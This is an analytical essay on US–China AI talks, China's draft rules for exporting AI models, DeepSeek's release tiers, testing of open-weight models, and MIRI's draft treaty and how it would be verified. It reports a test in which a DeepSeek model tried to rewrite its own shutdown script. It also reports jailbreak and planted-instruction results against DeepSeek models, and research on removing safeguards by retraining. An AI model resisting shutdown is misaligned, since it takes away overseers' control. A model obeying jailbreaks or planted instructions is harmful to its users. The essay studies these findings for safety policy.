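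Some analysts value the arrangements more than the announcements. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told Wu that the emphasis on working-level talks and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Before the talks began, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Chen that the results would probably be limited, but that a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important starting point. China's government called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

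Others saw little value in the dialogue. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) described a Washington summit "short on breakthroughs", with more pomp than substance. Bessent does not claim much for the dialogue either. In his 10 November speech he said the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, and after Shenzhen he argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to stay ahead.

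The optimists and the sceptics mostly agree about what happened but disagree about whether regular talks will lead to limits on AI. The record gives the optimists only modest support. According to Asia Society, the channel that began in Geneva did not survive the change of American president. The maritime talks that Godek and Elmgren admire are evidence that two militaries can keep meeting, which is useful at sea, but not that such meetings lead either side to give up a capability.

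The Trump administration proposed the incident channel and sent its Treasury Secretary to negotiate it. Evidence that the administration wants anything beyond the channel and the exchange of testing methods is harder to find.

It would be fair to call the channel a foundation if the two governments named the offices at each end, agreed on a list of incidents that require a call, and ran a practice alert. These steps would reveal more about the channel than another summit declaration. Each is easy to take, so a failure to take them within a year would suggest that the channel is not a foundation.

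### What the dialogue should aim at

MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep the dialogue from becoming a negotiation. Its two main topics, which they take from the researchers Christina Knight and Scott Singer, would be a shared understanding of the risks and the best ways to reduce them. Each side would offer its methods for dealing with a short list of risks that engineers can treat as technical problems. Red lines and restrictions on releasing models might come later, once the two sides had rebuilt some trust. Any discussion of export controls or joint regulation would take place in separate talks.

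Talks in which experts only explain how tests work make sense after Geneva. The experts have no negotiating position to protect, and their listeners have less reason to suspect a trap because they aren't about to sign anything. Such talks also suit the Trump administration, which would probably walk away from anything that looked like international regulation.

Several Chinese specialists want something similar. The scholar quoted by aisafetychina considers a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and prefers narrow subjects on which the two countries' interests overlap. Her examples include technical exchanges on safety tests, exercises in which officials rehearse an AI emergency, and agreement on terminology. The confusion over "SI" suggests that agreeing on terminology would be useful. CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, would begin with misuse by people outside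 government, especially cyberattacks and biological weapons.

Chris McGuire, the former Biden official who favors tighter chip controls, wants the talks to produce actual constraints that are stricter for China than for the United States. Beijing seems unlikely to accept that, particularly after insisting that limits apply equally. But McGuire is right that sharing technical knowledge will not stop a company from publishing a dangerous model if its government is willing to allow it.

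Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told Chen before the New York talks that they came "at the most critical juncture" and that "it is now or never". MacCarthy and Schonander's gradual approach depends on having time, but open models have been reaching the abilities of closed ones within a few months. Several generations of models could therefore be published during two years of confidence-building, before anyone proposed a limit.

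The disagreement is therefore largely about speed, and the choice of first subject could narrow it. The experts could begin with one question, such as how to tell whether an open-weight model would help an amateur make a pathogen. MacCarthy and Schonander could support this as a technical exchange, since neither government would be promising anything. If the experts agreed on a test, McGuire and Triolo would have the part of a release limit that takes longest to build. Officials would have to be careful about what they shared, because details of how a model fails the test could help someone make the pathogen.

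## Rules for releasing open-weight models

A shared test for dangerous open-weight models would achieve little unless someone could withhold a model that failed it. The Chinese government has been building legal means to do this, and DeepSeek has promised to withhold some of its own models. Neither acted under an agreement with the United States, so their rules are good evidence of how far China will restrain itself without one.

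### Beijing's meetings with developers

In early summer 2026, China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies to discuss limiting foreigners' access to the country's best AI models, according to three people familiar with the meetings who spoke to Reuters (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Two of the three said the limits might cover open models as well as closed ones. Officials had not decided how broad the limits would be and might apply them only to future models.

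The officials seem to have been concerned with rivalry at least as much as safety. They discussed making it a national security offence to leak AI technology and restricting who could invest in Chinese start-ups. They also feared that Washington would use Anthropic's Mythos against China. The motive matters because a government worried about a rival might still share a strong model with friendly countries, while one worried about criminals would not want it to circulate anywhere.

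In May, Chinese legal experts discussed a tiered system for releasing models. Basic open-source tools would need only a simple filing, and more advanced ones would need a security review. Developers would be barred from publishing the most sensitive frontier models, or allowed to offer them only inside China. Anyone in China could send a model's published weights abroad, so in practice a developer restricted to China would have to keep the weights private.

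Some foreign analysts expected Beijing to tighten its rules soon. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told the South China Morning Post that China might "make the same calculation as the US" and find the strongest models too dangerous to release, especially openly (Shen, 2026). Six days later, Mark MacCarthy wrote in Tech Policy Press that China was moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed. But Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

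### The October draft on technology exports

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry published a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. Companies need a licence to export restricted technologies. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI. The public had until 15 November to comment.

A temporary rule took effect on the day of the announcement. Until the final catalogue is in force, companies must register before they export any of the listed technologies, and state the recipient, destination country, intended use and expected value. These details are hard to provide for an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

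The ministry put the technical thresholds in an annex. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, lists three: more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute, more than 2 trillion parameters, and ability that ranks among the world's top ten. Caixin (2026), a Chinese business outlet, also reports that the draft restricts the export of models with more than 2 trillion parameters. Neither source says whether a model must meet one threshold or all three.

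Size is only a rough guide to danger, because a smaller model with the right training can be better at hacking than a larger one. The draft partly allows for this. According to Yuyuan Tantian, it would ban the export of models trained on what China classes as "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size. But these categories protect China's secrets, so they would not cover a small model trained on virology papers from public journals.

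How strictly the draft treats a restricted model depends on how the company offers it abroad, as the ministry's spokesperson explained:

| How the company offers the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or a programming interface | Not covered |
| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | Not covered |
| Installed on a foreign customer's servers | Licence needed |
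| Installed on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| As published weights | Automatic licence |
| As weights that were already public | Not covered |

Early readers disagreed about whether this made open release harder. The Reuters account in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) emphasised control but also mentioned the simplified licences. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) described concern that Chinese companies would find it harder to take their models overseas. Yuyuan Tantian disputed the impression that China was closing the door, and pointed out that the ministry had spent more of its explanation on what the rules didn't cover than on what they did.

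The reassuring reading is closer to the truth for open weights. The spokesperson said that companies with automatic licences could export almost as soon as they reported. According to Yuyuan Tantian, DeepSeek and MiniMax registered, then published models and licensed them abroad, all within six days of the announcement. A company that wants to install its best model on a foreign bank's servers faces a bigger obstacle.

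As a safety rule, this is backwards, because a company would need officials' approval to give a model to one bank but would automatically receive a licence to release it to everyone, including criminals. It makes more sense as industrial policy, because open models win foreign users for China, while a private deal could give a competitor a company's most valuable methods. Yuyuan Tantian says one aim of the system is to stop sensitive technology from leaving under the guise of business cooperation.

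### Whether the draft could stop a dangerous release

One part of the draft, which looks more like a safety rule, would ban the export of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict technology that helps people find software flaws. The spokesperson said such tools could harm humanity's "common security" if non-state groups obtained them, Xinhua reported.

The ban's effect depends on what officials count as malicious-code technology. Strong general models can write working attacks, as Moonshot's own tests of K3.1 Pro showed. If the ban covered such models, nobody could lawfully publish one in China, because automatic licences apply to restricted technologies, not banned ones. A ban on only specialised hacking tools would barely affect open-weight models. The releases by DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot since October suggest that officials are interpreting the ban narrowly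 for now.

A cyber threat to Chinese interests seems more likely to make Beijing stricter than the Communist Party's fear of dissidents armed with open models. If so, a serious attack that used a Chinese open model against a Chinese company might change policy faster than any talks with Washington. Fear of dissidents is a common guess, but Webster doubts it because China already monitors its internet closely and the strongest models need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity.

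Even in its lenient form, the October system would be useful to negotiators. Registration gives Beijing notice of a release, and licensing gives it a legal opportunity to intervene. To carry out an agreement with the United States, officials could require open-weight models to pass a test before receiving the automatic licence. They would not need a new system, and they could present the requirement as a revision of Chinese export law.

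The draft also offers extra help with exports to members of WAICO, the international AI organisation that China founded. That exception would have to exclude any model covered by a joint limit, because a model too dangerous to publish would also be too dangerous to share with 38 governments.

### How DeepSeek decides what to publish

DeepSeek published a 12-page policy on 3 December 2026 that goes further than the ministry's draft. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that the company remains committed to open weights but now requires one approval to offer a model online and another to let people download it. A model approved for online use can therefore still be refused an open-weight release.

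A recent test by Concordia AI, a Beijing research group, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script for its own shutdown in 12% of trials with the provider's safety filters running, and in 40% without them. Those filters run on the provider's servers, so they apply to the online model but not to downloaded copies. DeepSeek now promises to test every model without the filters before publishing it.

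The company tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. For each, it compares the new model with the strongest open model anyone can already download and with the leading closed models that customers can reach online. It then puts the model in one of three tiers:

| Tier | How the model compares on a given danger | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
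|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At least as strong as the best open model, but short of the leading closed ones | A red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, tests without filters, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | As strong as the leading closed models, or stronger | Proof of a documented safety margin below the critical thresholds, and the committee's approval |

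Ranking each danger separately is sensible, because a model with mediocre scores overall could still be the best available at designing a pathogen.

The comparison rests on the idea that a release does harm only if it gives people something they did not have. If a stronger hacking model is already free to download, holding back a weaker one does not protect anyone. OpenAI used similar reasoning when it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and it still fell short of OpenAI's closed o3 model (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They concluded that the larger model might increase the biological abilities available in open models, but only slightly.

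But the thresholds for these tiers rise as models improve. Suppose the best open model scores 60 on a hacking test and the best closed model scores 85. DeepSeek then publishes an L2 model that scores 70. Any other model that scores below 70 is now in L1, so a developer using the same tiers could publish it under standard procedures. When the best closed model reaches 95, a model that scores 86 drops from L3 to L2 without becoming any safer. A series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the one before, could therefore lead to the release of a very dangerous model.

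Only the red-line analysis can stop this, because it assesses whether a model is too dangerous in absolute terms. DeepSeek borrows its red-line categories from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers and does not commit to publishing its full analyses for the strongest models, so outsiders would have to trust its decision in close cases.

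DeepSeek has taken some precautions against bias in its own reviews. Its ethics committee must have at least seven members, and the people who test a model must be independent of those who release it. Future model cards, the short documents that accompany releases, must state which risks the company examined and why it decided to publish. Anyone can check whether a card includes this statement.

Holding back weights would also cost DeepSeek money. Webster points out that Chinese companies have too few chips to train new models and also serve all their users. Releasing weights helps these companies because other people can then run the models on their own hardware. American chip controls may therefore make Chinese developers more reluctant to keep a dangerous model closed.

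### American support for open models, and American tests

American officials have backed open models under both Biden and Trump. In a July 2024 report cited by MacCarthy and Schonander, the government acknowledged that safeguards are hard to maintain because users can modify a downloaded model without its developer's knowledge. It still placed no restrictions on open models, and the Trump administration encouraged them in its 2025 plan.

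The US government tests Chinese models through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, published in the autumn of 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models were ahead on almost all of them, with the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking.

CAISI also examined how easily people could misuse the models. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times more likely than agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to distract them from their task.

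These results are worrying for a company that uses a DeepSeek model for customer service. They are less useful for judging whether DeepSeek should have published the weights, because a determined user can strip the refusals from an American open model too. The harm a model could do without refusals matters more to that decision. DeepSeek's models were less worrying in that respect, at least in 2025, because they were weaker at hacking.

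According to Webster, a joint British and American assessment in July 2026 rated recent top Chinese models as significantly behind in offensive hacking ability.

China has begun similar work. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper report in The Wire China that in 2025 the Cyberspace Administration asked developers of open models to assess security flaws more thoroughly. A leading think tank with government ties tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. Officials in both countries therefore have some technical experience to bring to a joint test.

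American officials have also used test results as advertising. When CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". In the same period, officials and politicians pressed for limits on Chinese models. MacCarthy lists a joint investigation by two House committees, bans in the Defense Department and other agencies, and instructions to American embassies to publicise the models' dangers. A Chinese official who knew of this could reasonably ask whether an American safety test was meant to find dangers or to win customers.

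A complete ban would hurt American companies too. MacCarthy cites the analyst Paul Kedrosky, who estimates that Chinese open models account for more than a third of businesses' AI use through the service OpenRouter. Airbnb reportedly uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service. American businesses would therefore benefit from a test that let them keep using Chinese models safely.

### A working group, or a certificate

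Loke and Casper propose steps that would not need a treaty, beginning with a working group. American and Chinese specialists in technology and policy would meet regularly, with advice from leading developers, to compare their main concerns and methods. If that went well, the group could write shared standards for high-risk open-weight models and help clear up misunderstandings. It might later discuss red lines for closed models.

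They argue that both governments want open models to flourish and that one disaster could turn the public in both countries against these models. Open-weight AI, they write, "doesn't need a ‘Chernobyl Moment’". The argument is shrewd because it gives supporters of open models a reason to want limits. But they may overestimate how much attention the public would pay. After a cyberattack, few people would know or care whether the attackers had used an open model.

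MacCarthy proposes a certification system that could begin without China. A neutral technical body would set safety standards covering hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. Authorised auditors would test every model, American or Chinese, open or closed, and certify those that passed. Cloud companies and download sites would then refuse to host foreign open models without a certificate. China could set up a similar system or rely on the American one.

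Congress could create such a system by itself, and MacCarthy notes that several state laws and a draft House bill already take a similar approach. The system would also give Chinese developers a strong reason to comply, since losing Hugging Face would cut them off from many foreign users. But China blocks Hugging Face at home, so a rule for American platforms would do little about downloads inside China. Beijing would also resent the United States deciding by law which Chinese models most of the world could easily find.

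The two plans would work well together. A working group could agree on the tests, and each country could then require its own platforms to check that models have passed them. Chinese developers would be more likely to trust a certificate if Chinese scientists had helped design the test behind it.

### An imaginary model from test to release

Suppose the two governments have such a system, and a company in Hangzhou wants to publish a new model called Lantern. The governments have agreed on a biology test and a hacking test, each scored out of 100, with higher scores meaning greater danger. No one may publish a model that scores above 60 in biology or 80 in hacking.

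The company registers the planned release with the commerce ministry, removes its safety filters and has a Chinese laboratory run the tests. The laboratory also tries retraining the model for harm, because its users could do the same. It gets these results:

| Test | Best open model | Best closed model | Lantern | Lantern after retraining on filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 45 | 70 | 72 | 41 |
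| Hacking | 60 | 85 | 74 | 73 |

Lantern is over the limit in biology, so the ministry withholds the licence. The company may still sell access online, where it can filter requests and ban customers. To publish the weights, it has to make the model less dangerous, so it removes the most hazardous biology from the training data and retrains Lantern, which takes four months and costs a lot of money.

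The new version passes both tests. Its biology score is now below that of the best open model, so publishing it adds little danger. Its hacking score is still higher than any open model's, so the company gives the weights to a group of trusted defenders six weeks before everyone else. They use Lantern to look for flaws in widely used software, and the software's makers fix the worst ones.

The auditor then issues a certificate with a digital fingerprint of the file. Hugging Face checks that the uploaded file has the same fingerprint, then puts the file online. CAISI downloads the model that afternoon and repeats the tests.

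This last step lets each government check whether the other reported its results honestly, which it normally couldn't do if each country tested only its own models. The Americans don't see Lantern before its release, but because the model is open, they can check the Chinese result afterwards. If CAISI also got a biology score of 41, it would have more reason to trust the laboratory next time.

If CAISI got a score of 65 instead, American platforms could remove the file, but people would already have copies. The working group would try to find out whether the laboratory had cheated or CAISI had used better methods. China could delay the company's next release, or the two sides could lower the limit to leave a larger margin for error.

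The delay would also pressure the company to hurry. If a rival published a model that scored 75 on the hacking test during those four months, Lantern would no longer be the strongest. Under tiers like DeepSeek's, the company could then skip the six weeks with defenders, but it would have lost much of the attention it had hoped to win. A rule covering every developer in both countries would reduce that pressure, though developers elsewhere could still publish first.

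### What testers can miss

A test can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. A low score means only that the testers, with the time and tools they had, failed to get anything worse out of the model. Other people may succeed later by building better software around it or combining it with another model, and if its weights are already public, nobody can recall them.

Testers can reduce this risk by trying to make the model more dangerous themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Loke and Casper cite research that found people with small budgets and varying expertise could improve open models and direct them towards biological or cyber harm. A laboratory that tested only the version the developer planned to publish would therefore underestimate the danger. Negotiators would have to decide how hard the laboratory should try. If they agreed on a test budget of $100,000, they could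 infer little from a pass about what a hostile government could do with $10 million.

Yuyuan Tantian argues that testing is much cheaper than training, so people without the resources to build a frontier model can still check one. This is true, and it matters because neither country needs the other's chips to verify a release. But cheap tests, such as a list of questions, find less than more expensive ones, such as Britain's simulated networks, which take far more work to build.

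### Building safeguards that last

The task would be easier if developers could build safeguards that survived retraining. Most current models learn to refuse dangerous requests near the end of training, after they have gained the knowledge to answer them. MacCarthy and Schonander call the security of open models an unsolved technical problem and think both countries would gain from working on it together.

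In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues tried to build safeguards that attackers could not remove by retraining the model. During training, they repeatedly simulated such an attack and adjusted the model to make the attack fail. They reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of hostile retraining. Later that year, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, by Qi, Wei and colleagues, examined several such methods and found that safeguards could appear much more durable than they were. A safeguard that resists the attacks its developers anticipated may fail against a slightly different one.

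Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They removed text related to biological threats from the training data and trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They then tried to teach the models the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added later, and showed no loss of ability in other subjects.

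This is the most promising result so far, but the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone gave it to them, for example through a search tool. They were also far smaller than frontier models, while the Chinese draft concerns models with over 2 trillion parameters. A much larger model might infer some of the missing knowledge from other things it had learned.

Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for hacking. Dangerous biology depends on specialised facts that a developer can leave out without making the model much worse at ordinary tasks. By contrast, Moonshot's filtering left K3.1 Pro with most of its hacking ability. A joint standard could therefore require biology filtering fairly soon, but for hacking it would probably have to delay releases so that defenders could fix software first.

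Filtering also suits an agreement because companies would not have to reveal much to each other. Chinese and American developers could share a list of subjects to leave out of their training data, and outsiders could test whether a published model could answer questions about them. The list would need to be handled with some care, since an attacker could learn from it what experts consider most useful.

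### Easier to check but harder to ask for

Loke and Casper argue for beginning with open-weight models because checking them requires no "blind trust" and no special equipment in the other country. That is rare in arms control, but it applies only after the weights are published, since an unreleased open-weight model is as secret as a closed one. American researchers can prove that a Chinese company has published a model that fails the agreed test, but by then people have downloaded it. Verification would work as a deterrent, because a company would hesitate to cheat if the whole world could find out the next day, embarrassing both the company and its government. That might be enough for companies that plan to publish many more models, but it would do little to stop one that cared only about a single release.

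MacCarthy and Schonander are more worried that Beijing would see pressure on open models as an indirect way to hold China back. The United States would also be asking China for something it does not ask of its own developers.

On the day this warning appeared, MacCarthy also published the plan for certificates, which could keep uncertified Chinese models off American platforms. The two positions are compatible if, as seems likely, MacCarthy objects to asking China to give up open models but not to asking that all models meet the same standard. Chinese officials may not accept that distinction. If American auditors failed several Chinese models and passed every American one, they would distrust the test even if the results were correct.

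Loke and Casper see the same danger and admit that both sides may be tempted to use safety standards against each other. The two countries could make that harder by designing the test together, applying it to American open models such as Amazon's Ergo, and letting laboratories in each country repeat the other's results. They could also agree that no official may use the results to promote their own country's products, though that rule might be the hardest to enforce.

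China's steps since July have made the warning somewhat less serious. DeepSeek has voluntarily adopted a release test and Beijing is introducing licences for AI exports, so it is difficult to call such tests an American trick or such licences an attack on Chinese companies. American negotiators would do best to start from these measures. They could ask Beijing to require every Chinese developer to do roughly what DeepSeek has promised, with agreed limits instead of each company's own judgement, and offer to require the same of American developers.

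Under that offer, the United States would have to exercise a legal power over open releases that it has so far chosen not to use, and American companies would lose some freedom to publish.

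## A draft treaty to limit AI development and how it would be verified

A test before release cannot stop a company from training a dangerous model and keeping it for its own use. To prevent that, the two governments would have to limit training itself, which happens out of sight. The most detailed plan for this comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with present methods would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains 15 draft articles with a commentary on each. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will to adopt the agreement doesn't yet exist, and they call their numbers best guesses. The draft is still useful to people who think extinction unlikely, because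 any verified limit on training would face most of the same problems.

### What the draft would forbid

Article I bans the development of superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This is much narrower than the Trump administration's use of the term for all AI. Nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce such a system, so Article IV limits training compute instead:

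| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run, which may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

These limits are so low that training DeepSeek's V3 model again, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, would be illegal. China's draft export rules use a threshold of 10²⁶. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists three other proposals that would ban training above 10²⁵ or 10²⁷. Scher and colleagues chose a lower number because nobody knows how much computation is dangerous, and because better methods will make models of any given size more capable. People could keep using existing models.

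Article VIII of the draft treaty restricts research that would make general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, spread training across many small sites, or improve AI chips. Specialised work such as drug discovery stays legal. The main American precedent for such limits is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen worked it out. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that violates freedom of speech, so American courts might block the treaty's research restrictions even after a president signed it.

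China would have its own objection to Article VIII. Huawei is about four years behind Nvidia, and a ban on chip research would keep it there. Article VI would also let the United States veto any sale of chipmaking machines to China. Chinese officials who fear being fixed in second place would see both articles as strong evidence. But the draft presumes approval for sales of finished chips between members. China could therefore buy Nvidia's best chips if it kept them in monitored buildings, and the American controls on those chips would largely end.

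### Why the United States and China would lead

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. That would give the two governments time to recruit all the other countries, which would have a reason to join because only members could own large groups of AI chips.

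The draft treaty puts an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. Every Council decision needs both countries' consent. A technical body does the daily work, and its director can tighten the limits in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but Beijing would not want it to sign as a state. Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

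Equal votes might appeal to Xi, who has asked that the two countries treat each other as equals. They would appeal less to the Trump administration, which dislikes international regulators and would have to accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

### Registers, inspections and penalties

Article V covers any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares this to the computers of a well-funded university laboratory. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government would have to move all such groups into declared buildings and hand over a register of the chips. Inspectors would follow every new chip from the factory to one of these buildings, and a factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. If inspectors couldn't tell what a chip was doing, its owner would have to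 switch it off.

The cut-off of 16 follows from the limits on training. At a realistic pace, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would reach 10²² operations in a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴.

A member that suspected cheating could request a challenge inspection, a search at short notice. The inspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and would face at most 20 such searches a year. But the Council would have to approve each search by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto searches on their own territory. A veto would look like an admission of cheating, and both countries would keep using their own spies and satellites. Even so, the veto is an odd weakness in a treaty written for governments that distrust each other. Negotiators could fix it by letting a search go ahead unless both governments objected.

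Penalties have the same problem, because the accused country would have to agree before the Council could order extra monitoring, take away its chips or call for sanctions. Article XII therefore lets any member act alone. That member should begin with measures such as sanctions but may, as a last resort, sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment. Other members promise not to treat a "measured" attack as a provocation.

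The precedents include Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the 2025 airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and the United States have many, so the threat of such an attack is more believable against a small country outside the treaty than against either of the two countries that would run it.

A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but would have to give up or disable its large groups of chips and its chipmaking machines. An American president who signed would risk losing most of the country's AI industry if the treaty did not last.

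### Ways to check compliance

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for controlling AI through its hardware. Inspectors would have to stop monitored chips from doing forbidden work, bring new chips under monitoring, and find hidden ones, which the researchers expect to be the hardest part. In the worst case, officials can cut the power to a building they know about or close the few factories that make advanced chips, but neither measure would stop chips already running in a building they haven't found.

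| Method | What it detects | What it exposes | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Chips that never reached a declared building | Companies' customers and military purchases | Days for the largest sites, up to two years for the smallest |
| On-site inspection | Undeclared chips and forbidden training at a known site | Training code and data | No new technology needed |
| Devices on chips | Forbidden work by a particular chip | Users' work, if the design is poor | Two to five years |
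| Devices on a data centre's cables | Secret results leaving the building | Little, if the checks are secure | A few months for a demonstration |
| Satellites and spying | Large undeclared data centres | The abilities of whoever is watching | Already in use |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects, false records and banned research | State secrets and the informant's identity | New laws, but no new technology |

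New chips are fairly easy to count. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), rate factory inspections as highly feasible within a year. Existing chips are harder to count, and Epoch AI has traced only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million might stay unaccounted for even after more work. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Beijing would have to admit to having those chips to register them, so the treaty would probably need an amnesty.

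On-site inspection would expose more of a company's secrets than the draft's other verification methods. Inspectors could read all the code and data for a monitored training run. They could not take any files away, but an engineer could still remember a good training method. American companies already accuse Chinese ones of distilling their models, and OpenAI seems very unlikely to open its code to inspectors from Beijing.

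Devices could reduce the need for in-person inspections. One kind sits on the chip and reports or restricts what the chip does. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop a version that can resist covert tampering by a government. A year after that estimate, they had seen little progress.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching devices to the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. Each device turns the passing data into a hash, a short fingerprint that does not reveal the data. An auditor can later pick some fingerprints and demand the original data, which goes to a secure facility for checking. If the operator hands over altered data, the fingerprints will not match. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could develop a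 demonstration device in a few months. A version that both governments trusted would surely take longer.

No single verification method is good enough, so most plans combine several. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six layers, of which some are on the chips, some are around them, and some rely on people.

Inspectors may be able to detect banned research only through people, because a handful of researchers could do it on ordinary computers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms, some for finding covert projects and others for monitoring known organisations and chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are essential. Inspectors could interview many of these people and track where they work.

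The draft also offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. This would probably work better in the United States than in China, where an engineer who reported a secret project to a body half run by Americans could expect to be treated as a spy. American officials would know that this made their own country's violations easier to detect than China's.

### How small a hidden data centre could be

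Satellites can find large data centres because the chips produce a lot of heat. A site with 10,000 H100s needs about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a small building. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a program for classifying sites found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size.

The table combines their findings with the training speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, and adds the time each site would need for a much larger run of 10²⁶ operations.

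| Size in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁶ | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Its size, power lines and cooling plant |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Cooling towers or large chillers |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Very little, since hospitals and hotels have similar chillers |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Almost nothing, since it fits in a 12-metre container |

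A government could exceed the limit in MIRI's draft treaty in 12 days at a site that would not stand out in satellite images, but the resulting model would be weaker than ones anyone can already download. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations within a few months would take around 10,000 chips, and a site of that size is usually visible. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would therefore be much easier to verify than MIRI's, though it would also allow far more capable models.

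These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might be able to conceal a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though the larger one would be difficult to hide.

### How likely detection has to be

Inspectors will always miss some cheating, and how much a treaty can tolerate depends on what a cheat stands to gain. Suppose a government that complies gets 0, one that cheats undetected gains L, and one that gets caught loses S. If the chance of detection is p, the expected payoff from cheating is:

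(1 − p)L − pS

Complying is better when this is negative, which means that p must be greater than L/(L + S).

If the value of a secret lead (L) is 6 and the penalty for cheating (S) is 4, the chance of detection has to exceed 6/10, or 60%, to deter cheating. If a government expects a secret lead in AI to bring lasting leadership of the world and values it at 36, the threshold rises to 36/40, or 90%. The other side would have to raise the penalty from 4 to 24 to bring the threshold back to 60%. A government that cares about relative gains will also set L higher, because it counts the rival's loss as a benefit.

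This model leaves out the value of the treaty. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1. A country that cheats then gains only 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if its rival catches it in time, so cheating is worse than complying when the chance of being caught in time exceeds 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

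Inspectors must also detect a secret project early enough for the other country to respond. In Gan's example, the leading country has 12 months to respond to a secret advance at the start of the pause but less than six after two years, because the number of chips keeps growing and a secret project would have more of them to work with. Inspectors then have half the time to achieve the same 32% chance of success, which takes about twice as much monitoring. After 19 months, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

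The figures in months depend on values Gan made up for illustration, but the trend is a real problem for any long pause. Article VI of the draft partly addresses this by letting the Council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year.

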